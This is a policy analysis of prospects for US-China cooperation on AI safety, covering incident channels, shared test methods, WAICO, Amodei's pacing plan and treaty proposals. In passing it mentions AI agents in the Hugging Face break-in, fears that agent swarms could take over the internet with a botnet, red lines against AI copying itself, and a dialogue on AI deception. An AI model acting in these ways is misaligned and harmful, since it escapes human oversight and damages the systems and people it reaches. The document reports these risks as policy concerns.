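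These rankings are based on reasoning and historical precedent, since there have been few government exchanges from which to measure leaks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from a meeting of AI scientists, gives a slightly more optimistic view. It cites Bucknall and colleagues but includes some risk evaluations among the areas where competitors can work together, as Boeing and Airbus do when they share aviation safety information.

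The favourite precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. In the early 1960s the United States shared its basic design with the Soviet Union. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. AI safety techniques are harder to share, as RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) points out, because many have other uses. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers, for instance, makes it both safer and more capable. Sheehan's rule of thumb is to weigh the gain in safety against the gain in capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to have it.

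### Five candidate subjects

*Incident warnings* are the furthest advanced, since the two governments have already agreed to set up a channel. One side would tell the other what happened, which systems were affected and whether it was deliberate. A warning could show a rival where a model or network is weak and how the government found out about the incident. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests rules for deciding which incidents need an international response. One of its ten cases is a network of more than 280 websites, linked to Russian military intelligence, that planted propaganda for AI models to learn from. The network was identified by intelligence analysts, journalists and outside auditors rather than by monitoring of the AI systems, so a government that reported something similar might expose a source.

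The two sides can reduce this risk by first agreeing on what counts as an incident and what a report must contain, which they can do without describing a real case. Xiao would begin with named contact points in the relevant agencies. She notes that most people who understand frontier AI work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore proposes a dedicated line between Chinese developers and the authorities. As an example of why the two countries need each other, Xiao cites the Hugging Face break-in, which she says defenders contained with help from an open model made by the Chinese company Z.ai.

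*Test methods* are more sensitive, because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can come close to working out how to build it. In *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, an April essay in Foreign Affairs, Knight and Singer (2026) propose that the two countries share how they look for dangers but not what they find. The countries could discuss how to organise red teams, the groups that attack a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses, while keeping specific tactics secret. They could also discuss content filters and other controls outside the model, but nothing that requires access to its inner workings. Cai, on the Chinese side, sets nearly the same limits, so this exchange looks acceptable to both countries as long as neither asks for access to the inner workings of the other's models.

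It is less clear who would conduct the talks. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier models. The two sides may also mean different things by a safety test. Knight and Singer note that Chinese regulators long focused on politically sensitive content, although their concerns are now widening.

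In May, Bessent stressed the aim of keeping dangerous models from non-state actors. The Fudan research assistants explain that this aim appeals to both governments because it turns attention from what the two states do to a threat they share. Officials could exchange general standards for protecting model weights from theft while keeping the details of their own security secret.

But many Chinese models are open, so nobody needs to steal them, and their developers cannot control who uses them. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard tricks got harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, against 8 percent for comparable American systems. Washington has an obvious interest in safer Chinese models, but Cai rules out using safety as a reason to restrict open ones. MacCarthy and Schonander agree that the United States should not try to restrict them,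 partly because it encourages open models itself. They propose that the two countries work on making open models more secure, which is still an unsolved technical problem. Beijing may be changing course for its own reasons. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. If it does, agreement on this subject will be much easier.

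*Biological and cyber misuse* usually appear together in these proposals, but the two governments' interests in one differ from their interests in the other. Neither government gains if a stranger can make a pathogen with a chatbot's help. Knight and Singer suggest comparing methods for laboratory studies that use harmless substitutes to measure whether AI helps people of varying skill make dangerous substances. They would leave out the biological details and the methods for getting help from the model, because a careless exchange could spread the knowledge that both sides want to contain.

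The US and Chinese governments want some of the same cyberattack abilities as criminals do. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, doubts that either would give up using AI to attack through undiscovered software flaws. Xiao proposes voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, and agreed categories of protected infrastructure. The governments could list hospitals as a category without revealing anything, but explaining how a particular grid might fail would help a rival attack it. Criminals would ignore such a list, so its main value would be in restraining the two governments, which would probably make it harder to agree on than anything on biology.

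The two countries have already endorsed *human control of nuclear weapons*. In Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao details his proposals for extending the Lima statement. He would bring in Britain, France and Russia, take the principle to the United Nations, and perhaps later extend it to other strategic weapons. For the risk assessments, specialists would break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps and look for what AI could get wrong at each.

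A country can repeat the principle without revealing how its military works, but a detailed study of each step could show where that military relies on machines, and so where an enemy might deceive them. China probably has more to lose from such openness than the United States because its arsenal is smaller. Qi Haotian, writing in the same volume, warns that AI could help the stronger side find and destroy the other's nuclear forces. Sun himself advises against rushing into substantive military talks and would leave much of the detail to unofficial meetings for now.

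### Talks outside government

Unofficial meetings of this kind, which diplomats call Track II, have run for years. The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua began theirs in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026. Their most concrete product is a glossary, first published in August 2024, that sets American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The glossary matters because a warning line is of little use if the people at each end mean different things by "incident". Brookings also published a report this year on a common understanding of the risks from non-state actors, as MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*.

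The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists rather than security specialists. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), an essay by Yaqi Li, reports five sessions since October 2023. At the March 2024 session in Beijing, participants named five technical red lines that AI should not cross, including copying itself without human approval and helping to develop weapons. The July 2025 session in Shanghai dealt with AI systems that deceive people. The statements are not binding, but they show that prominent American and Chinese researchers can agree on which AI dangers to worry about.

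Getting governments to use this work is harder. Li finds no mechanism for bringing the glossary's definitions into the American standards agency's work, and says the people who attend such dialogues have little contact with those who brief Congress on AI strategy. Chinese institutes are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves Western colleagues unsure whether a co-author is speaking independently. Li also believes that research cooperation has intensified despite the political freeze, while Xiao says that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. They may both be right, since Li is mostly describing organised programmes with private funding and Xiao is describing ordinary professional contact.

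### Whether a deal that limits nothing is worth having

An obvious objection is that these deals are easy to reach because they limit almost nothing. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former adviser, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Lima statement may sound like low-hanging fruit. MacCarthy and Schonander's own account supports the objection, since they say that neither country's policy depended on the other's promise and that the two governments negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. Sheehan admits that his approach "might well prove insufficient". Some critics think it would also do harm. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

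Supporters reply that small exchanges build habits and contacts that governments will need later. RAND's study of nuclear safety technology found that earlier engagement helped the United States and the Soviet Union cooperate. With China and Pakistan, the lack of earlier engagement hindered sharing, even though circumstances tended to favour it. These few cases cannot establish that engagement leads to cooperation, because governments that are already willing to cooperate also tend to talk more. Still, Bucknall and colleagues describe technical work that contributed to actual limits. American and Soviet specialists worked together on ways to verify nuclear tests, which helped arms control agreements advance.

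The record on AI is more mixed. MacCarthy and Schonander credit the Brookings-Tsinghua talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting of 2024. But the talks had been running for more than four years when Beijing chose a political delegation for Geneva, so contacts among scholars evidently did not influence the people who made that choice.

Knight and Singer point to a case where China tightened its rules without a bilateral deal. In 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. After an international outcry, Beijing punished him, outlawed unauthorised editing of inherited genes and set up a national ethics committee, and many of its rules now match Western ones, at least on paper. Foreign pressure and contact between experts seem to have helped, but so did China's embarrassment over the scandal.

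A more modest argument is that talking now keeps open the option of agreeing to a limit later. RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) starts from the premise that keeping this option open serves American interests, and proposes five lines of effort for doing so. The dialogue would have to put technical officials from both governments in regular contact, even if it produces no limit soon. Whether it does will depend on whom Bessent and He Lifeng bring.

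## The view that China wants shared rules but not American ones

Cai Cuihong's condition that the United States must not write the rules alone is also Chinese government policy. Since October 2023 Beijing has published an initiative and an action plan on the global governance of AI, and in July 2026 it founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) to help carry them out. If these documents reflect Beijing's real intentions, it would probably accept common AI rules that it had helped to write. Sceptics think Beijing published the documents mainly to win friends and customers.

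### The Chinese government's principles

China launched the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in its overseas infrastructure programme. The initiative is a short statement of principles. China (2025) submitted the same text to a UN commission two years later, so it still represents current policy. Its principles include giving development and security equal weight and reaching consensus through dialogue. They also include joint work to keep AI from terrorists and organised criminals, which is close to the aim Bessent gave for the bilateral talks in May 2026.

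The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Premier Li Qiang unveiled the thirteen-point road map in Shanghai, according to Arindrajit Basu's essay for Carnegie (2026). The plan's safety passage calls for testing AI systems according to their risk, sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies. All three would fit easily into the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up fourteen months later.

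Five ideas recur in these documents and in the speech that Xi gave at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026:

- *The United Nations at the centre.* Governments should agree on global rules there, and not in a smaller club.
- *An equal say for developing countries.* Xi wants richer countries to help poorer ones build up their own AI, and warned against a "new historical injustice".
- *No exclusive groups.* The 2023 initiative opposes blocs that hold back other countries' AI. Today the obvious example is Pax Silica.
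- *Open-source models as a public good.* Xi called for more open-source work, and Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI itself as "an international public good".
- *Respect for sovereignty.* Every country may choose its own path in developing AI, and suppliers of AI should respect the sovereignty of the countries they sell to.

In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans. In the next sentence he asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, in the English wording of Global Times' *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC* (2026). He named no country, but Chinese officials often use the phrase to complain about American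 chip controls. A Chinese negotiator who followed the speech closely would raise chips in a conversation about safety, much as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva in 2024.

Two of the five principles would make a strict agreement harder, whoever wrote it. One lets each country choose its own path, so nobody could limit a country's frontier models or send inspectors without its consent. Another supports open source, which would conflict with a rule against releasing dangerous models. Neither the initiative nor the action plan proposes a cap on AI development, so even an agreement drafted entirely by China might require little more than shared test methods and warnings.

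### The UN bodies that China prefers

The UN already has two bodies for this purpose, and the General Assembly set their terms in Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of experts who assess the evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments discuss it. China's action plan had endorsed both in July 2025, and the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. Neither body can make binding rules, and Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, writes that these initiatives cannot lead to binding regulation and that the UN is not discussing a treaty on AI.

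The UN is not neutral between the two powers either. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, where, as Magliveras notes, Asian and African countries have dominated the rhetoric for decades. Washington would have far less control over the wording there than in talks it convened itself, and its companies would have less influence. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression organisation, observes that China prefers UN processes in which governments make the decisions over those that also include companies and civil society, such as the Internet Governance Forum.

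### How WAICO works

Li proposed the organisation at the conference where he presented the action plan (Cao, 2025, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows standard-setting in China, lists thirteen of the founders under Asia, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Malaysia. Ten are African, including Kenya, Ethiopia and South Africa. Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela signed from Latin America, and Belarus and Serbia from Europe.

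Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, soon followed. By mid-August there were 38 members, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026). SESEC's list does not include the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea or any member of the European Union. Outlook Business' *China’s New AI Governance Body Explained* (2026) reported that India decided to stay out.

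Magliveras goes through the WAICO agreement article by article. Article 2 commits members to making AI available to all, widening cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and dealing with risks together. Article 3 restricts WAICO to civilian AI, so it could not take up the Lima statement on nuclear weapons or the military understanding that Bessent described after Shenzhen. The first function Article 3 lists is providing a platform to match supply and demand among members. Others are coordinating governance rules and technical standards, encouraging open-source development, and promoting convergence with the UN's work.

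A Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can admit observers, including states that have not joined, so the United States could attend without joining. Two thirds of the members form a quorum. Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two thirds of those present and voting can carry a decision. With the original 29 members, a quorum is 20, and if 20 vote, 14 votes are enough. (Magliveras gives 13, which is just short of two thirds.) China has no veto, so the other members could in principle outvote it.

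Members pay annual contributions based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. The Council may adjust each country's contribution for its level of development and ability to pay. It may also accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the money does not distort WAICO's work. Chinese AI companies could therefore help fund WAICO if the Council agreed.

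The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. On 6 November China became the first member to ratify it, through a one-sentence decision by the Standing Committee of its legislature, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The low threshold lets WAICO start early, but possibly with very few members. With three members, two would make a quorum, and if one of them abstained the other could decide alone. Magliveras warns that the organisation would then amount to a bilateral arrangement. Members can leave with a year's notice.

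WAICO has little power over safety. It can coordinate standards and spread good practice, which is roughly the third step on the list of commitments, after talking and warning of incidents. None of the functions Magliveras describes would let it inspect a data centre, demand an incident report or punish a member. He thinks it might one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, but he identifies no way to enforce them.

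### The case against rules from one competitor

A country that writes the rules for an industry it competes in can favour itself with rules that look fair. A freeze on computing power, for example, would apply to every country but preserve the American lead. A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would also sound neutral, but it would do more harm to Chinese companies that give their models away than to American companies that sell access to closed ones. Washington might have good safety reasons for either proposal, but Beijing could not easily tell whether those were the real reasons.

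Most other countries can also object that they were not consulted. The United States and China reached all their understandings on AI between themselves, although an engineered disease or a runaway cyberattack could harm any country. At the Shanghai conference, Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

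American officials have made this argument easier for Beijing to use. By August the State Department had drafted a letter to the 35 countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement in June, warning them against "duplicative initiatives". The Next Web noted that the letter had not yet been sent and did not mention China or WAICO. Still, a government that thinks Washington is about to make it choose sides will probably find China's complaint about exclusive groups more convincing.

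The same suspicion applies to rules from China. Magliveras calls WAICO a project "devised and so far executed by one state". The argument is also about fairness, and rules written by more countries are not necessarily safer. The consent of the United States and China counts for far more than that of Lesotho or Zambia in preventing loss of control over frontier AI. But stopping terrorists from misusing open models requires help from nearly every government, so the Chinese argument is much stronger there.

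### Influence and a market for Chinese models

Western critics see WAICO as a way for China to gain influence and spread its technology. *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), collects three versions of this criticism. Caster thinks an organisation like this matters less for its principles than for its meetings, training courses and technical standards, which gradually make Chinese practice look normal. He regards "sovereignty" as cover for state control of information.

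Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the institute, expects Chinese norms to spread more through Chinese infrastructure and models than through documents. She also thinks WAICO could give Beijing a standing group of supporters at the UN. If its 38 members voted together, they would cast about a fifth of the votes in the General Assembly.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, believes that China wants to make its open models the global default. It has had some success. The Next Web reports that the Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, were downloaded three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads in 2026 for Google's Gemma and 227 million for Meta's Llama. WAICO's platform for matching supply and demand could bring in more users. But García Herrero doubts that the strategy will make much money, because companies cannot charge a lasting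 premium for something that anyone can copy. WAICO therefore looks more likely to bring China influence than profit.

*China promotes AI sovereignty and open models* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, suggests that WAICO is a response to Pax Silica. But Li proposed WAICO about five months before Washington launched Pax Silica, so the idea cannot have begun that way. The rivalry may still have made Beijing move faster.

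Chinese officials and commentators reply that China is giving developing countries what they asked for. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) presents WAICO as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Any country may apply to join the organization. Xi has promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies in turn accuses Washington of drawing a "digital curtain" to split the world market.

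This does not refute the criticism, because a government can help poorer countries and gain influence over them at the same time. But it does explain why those countries might join even knowing that China could gain influence over them. Blablová herself says that access to AI is the main attraction, and that Washington's quickly changing rules on foreign use of American models may make China seem the steadier partner. SESEC leaves open whether the members will shape WAICO's standards or adopt Chinese ones. If the Council ever outvoted China, that would suggest the other members have real influence.

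### How China would answer an American draft

If this view is right, China's response to a US-led agreement would depend on who wrote it as well as what it required. Beijing has called for global rules since 2023 and would be embarrassed to reject a reasonable text outright. Its diplomats could instead propose amendments, such as a paragraph on help for developing countries, an exemption for open-source models or a sentence against defining national security too broadly. Washington could probably accept the first, but accepting the last would mean condemning its own export controls.

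Beijing could also publish a parallel text and invite WAICO's members to endorse it, or ask to move the whole negotiation to the UN. China would risk little by asking for the move, because the Trump administration would almost certainly refuse, given the president's hostility to "globalist regulation". Those who accuse Beijing of talking for show would predict the same request, so China's sincerity would have to be judged by what came next. If China meant it, Chinese officials should keep working on the substance with the Americans while the UN discussed the principles.

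China would be more likely to accept a text that both governments drafted. It stayed out of the State Department's 2023 declaration on military AI, which Washington wrote, but accepted the Lima statement and the September 2026 understandings, which it negotiated with Washington. None of these texts gave the UN or developing countries a role. Beijing was evidently willing to set aside some of its principles when Washington treated it as an equal, so it probably cares more about equal authorship than about the choice of forum. A US government that wanted China's signature could start with a joint drafting team and then take the text to the UN, as Sun Chenghao has proposed for the nuclear statement.

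## The view that pressure or a disaster would bring China to accept limits

The forecasts so far assume that Beijing's interests will stay the same. Other people think those interests could change enough for China to accept real limits on frontier AI, but they disagree about what would change them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic hopes that a long American lead would persuade China, while the founders of Gladstone AI expect that only a disaster would. Others think the threat of sabotage or a shared fear of extinction could.

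### Negotiating from a lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), which had made progress much faster since the summer. Second, the Hugging Face break-in made him fear that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not want to halt AI development, but he thought one or two extra years of safety research before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

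His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators.* Outside specialists, for example from the testing organisation METR, work inside each frontier company with desks, badges and laptops, and check whether it follows its own safety rules. Banks already have supervisors of this kind. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. *Democratic coordination.* Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this could break competition law, so they would need their governments' help.
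3. *Global coordination.* The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Amodei's second step would let American companies slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because he thinks China could dominate democracies militarily if it were ahead, for instance with AI-driven drones. To gain more time, he would widen the lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China and stopping smuggling and the remote use of foreign data centres. He would also guard against the theft of models and unauthorised distillation, which means training one model cheaply on the outputs of another. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argues that a wider lead over the next three to five years could leave both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

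The third step begins with modest agreements. The easiest is a ban on using AI to help make biological weapons. The next level is tests of powerful models before release and a global standards body, followed by a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI is much less likely, because a government could gain enormously by breaking it. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), his rule is that an agreement needs either strong verification or stakes low enough that cheating would not bring an overwhelming military advantage. The first two levels resemble the narrow deals that Chinese specialists already propose. Washington could offer them now, without waiting for a longer lead.

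The present lead is probably shorter than the time Amodei wants. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, puts Chinese models six to seven months behind, and perhaps two months more if one counts unreleased American models. But Chinese companies owe much of their speed to following American ones. They distil American models, and they can buy training data a few months late for a fraction of the price. The top American laboratories have about sixteen times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on its own should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation seems to cut that lead by about half.

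If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and might slow down too. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might even widen the lead. These estimates are rough because evidence on distillation is scarce. If they are about right, Washington already has some influence over China's pace and needs an agreement with Beijing less than Amodei's critics assume.

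Getting China to sign is harder. Its leaders would have to decide that they could not catch up soon, that staying behind was dangerous, and that the United States would keep its side of a bargain. History suggests that the weaker side prefers to sign after it has caught up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that Amodei's model for the speed limit is SALT, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. The Soviet Union signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, after it had roughly caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. China has refused nuclear talks while it is behind, and a longer American lead in AI could make it equally unwilling to discuss AI limits.

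Pressure may also speed up China's efforts to make its own chips. If those efforts succeed, Washington would lose its main leverage and Beijing would lose a reason to bargain. Supporters of the controls reply that this will take too long to matter. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies are in such a strong position that their main task is to avoid wasting it. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports an estimate from the company's policy paper that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would reach 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic is not neutral, because it competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls hold back.

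Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 essay, says the Chinese themselves expect to need ten years to catch up in chips. This partly supports Amodei's argument, since China would still be short of chips when his three to five years were over. But the essay also says Beijing can live with being a year or two behind because it expects to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons faster than the Americans. That weakens Amodei's argument, because a government with that plan is under little pressure to bargain.

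The New Indian Express column describes a mathematical model of the AI race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players decide whether to race or pause. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of AI, and how sure they are that there is a prize at all. In one outcome, which Amodei wants chip controls to prevent, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints to overtake it. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it has fewer chips. The column criticizes Amodei for giving chips three paragraphs and the sharing of incident data with Beijing one sentence. The model depends on its assumptions, but unlike Amodei's plan, it separates China's ability to build AI, which chip controls reduce, from its leaders' desire for a limit, which China would need to keep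 one voluntarily.

### Agreement after a catastrophe

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI think an "AI Chernobyl" would make the US and China want an agreement. In the example Jeremie gave on Shapira's podcast, 93 million people lose power for a month and two million of them die. After such a disaster, he expects Trump to meet Xi directly. In July, according to Nonzero, he said a treaty with China would have to be "on the table". By October he had given up on a treaty because of the Senate, but he still expected the two presidents to make a deal.

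A disaster would bring China to accept limits only if its leaders believed that AI, and not a hostile government, had caused it. They would also have to believe that a similar disaster could happen to them and that slowing AI development would prevent it.

There is some evidence that fear brings the two governments together. According to the Los Angeles Times, officials said in May that shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at breaking into computer systems, had prompted the quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Trump went to Beijing. Some Chinese specialists think going further may take a shock. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University doubted in September that the two sides would agree on concrete joint steps, such as a working group of experts, and told The Economist, in the article republished by Hindustan Times, that this "might also need some accident or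 crisis".

The Hugging Face break-in had much less effect on the two presidents than on Amodei. Two months later, the presidents agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, but not on any limits. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, thinks people may remember the September summit as a fatal blunder in which both governments and the AI industry "chose ceremony over action". Nobody died in the break-in, so it does not refute the Harris brothers' view, but it suggests that a near miss is not enough to bring about limits.

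Earlier disasters and near-disasters quickly led to agreements, but fairly narrow ones. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where the other side could not reliably detect them from a distance. Five months after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, governments adopted a convention that obliges them to warn each other of nuclear accidents, but they did not agree to build fewer reactors. If an AI disaster followed the same pattern, it would be more likely to produce a working channel for reporting incidents than a slowdown in AI development.

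A disaster might also make relations worse. Covid-19 killed millions of people and threatened both countries, but their governments blamed each other. Trump called it the "Chinese virus", while a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry suggested that the US Army might have brought it to Wuhan. An AI disaster could be even harder to explain, since one government might mistake the other's malfunctioning system for an attack, as Xiao Qian fears. *MAD problem* reports that some people in China already suspect American laboratories of using safety concerns to control the technology, and fear that requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain Chinese secrets.

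The two governments could reduce the danger of blame by agreeing now on who would investigate a serious accident and what records they would see. METR worked out much of what the agents did in the Hugging Face case, which suggests that independent investigators can establish the facts if a company gives them access. Blame would also be less of a problem if each country traced a disaster to one of its own companies, but nobody can arrange that or ensure that the first disaster is small enough to recover from. The Harris brothers think a disaster is coming, though they do not recommend waiting for one.

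### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that threats could produce restraint without a disaster or a signed agreement. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

The researchers start with what a rival would expect if one country were about to build superintelligence, as they define it. That country could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. The rival would lose either way, so it would have good reason to stop the project. It could begin by spying, then secretly tamper with the model's training, then openly attack the data centre's power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. A government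 that expects this has less reason to rush to build superintelligence. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) summarises their conclusion that a state that openly seeks a monopoly will provoke sabotage, and that such a race makes nobody safer.

Under this arrangement, China's leaders would only have to find an American monopoly intolerable and expect the Americans to feel the same about a Chinese one. They would also need to be able to detect a rapid attempt to build superintelligence in time, and to damage the project. They would not have to trust the United States or believe that AI could wipe out humanity.

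*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning by FP Analytics, a research service linked to Foreign Policy magazine. If Chinese leaders believed that American companies were close to building AI as capable as people, they might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American projects before the advantage became permanent. Bauschard uses this warning to argue against Amodei that a very large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat of the same reaction to deter both countries from trying to get that far ahead. Their plan is hard to combine with Amodei's, because a wider lead gives China more reason to attack.

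The obvious danger is escalation between two nuclear-armed countries. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to detect than a nuclear attack because it is gradual and mostly invisible. As The New Indian Express column observes, a data centre that is training its own successor looks from outside like one answering questions about recipes. A government that has to guess may attack too early, and the other may retaliate elsewhere, perhaps around Taiwan. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that even current American pressure on China's AI industry risks conflict and damages the prospects for a global safety framework.

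Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that governments can make the threats safer by telling each other which actions would bring which response, building large data centres far from cities, and beginning with forms of sabotage that kill nobody. But two governments can only make such things clear by talking about them, and there is no public sign that the Super Intelligence Dialogue covers them. Mild sabotage might also only delay a project.

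Events since the summer are a weak test of whether China would attack American data centres to stop AI development. Amodei says AI has begun to speed up its own development across the industry, but there is no public sign of such an attack. Beijing may think the dangerous point is still far off, lack the means to attack, or not reason this way at all. Deterrence would restrain American companies only in the final stage before superintelligence, and only if Washington believed China would act.

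### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, thinks that the last stretch is too late. It expects superintelligence built with anything like today's methods to kill everyone, whichever country builds it. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with four main limits:

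- *Training.* Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations. Inspectors would monitor training runs above 10^22.
- *Chips.* Countries would move their AI chips into declared data centres, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing.
- *Small facilities.* An unmonitored site could have no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about half a million dollars.
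- *Research.* Members would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to check.

People could go on using existing AI, but the halt might last for decades. By outside estimates, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about twenty times as many operations to train as the training limit would allow. Companies in both countries would have to stop building the kind of models they now compete over.

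The United States and China would lead the coalition, and the treaty would not work without both of them. Access to the coalition's AI services would encourage other states to join. Those that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and the loss of AI chips. If a state kept trying to build superintelligence, members could act to stop it, with sabotage or force as the last resort. If China stayed out, it would therefore face the same kind of threat as under Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's plan.

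Some supporters of limits would prefer to leave that threat unspoken. MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in Time in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. When Shapira asked the Harris brothers about having bombs ready, Jeremie said he disagreed with Yudkowsky on this: "Certain things don't have to be said."

The draft suits China better than Amodei's plan in one way. It would set the same ceiling on new models for both countries, so China would not have to stay in second place, although the Americans would keep their better existing models. But the sacrifice would be much greater, because both governments would give up progress that they count on for growth and military power. They would accept this only if they believed that superintelligence would probably destroy the country that built it, so that winning the race would be as bad as losing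 it. Leaders who did not believe this would see the treaty as an enormous sacrifice with no benefit.

The two governments probably do not share this belief. The Astral Codex Ten essay claims that the Chinese do not really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not be so relaxed about America getting there a year or two earlier. This is an inference from their behaviour, made before the events of 2026. Trump does not believe it either. He dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax" within days of Amodei's first essay.

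MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet. They wrote it so that governments would have a text ready if that changed. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Smith (2026) thinks that people who worry about AI should try to create that will, and that China in particular has to become "properly scared".

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the United States should act first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei again called a pause infeasible and undesirable, and proposed instead that American companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by only about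 two months. He believes making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States probably needs an international agreement.

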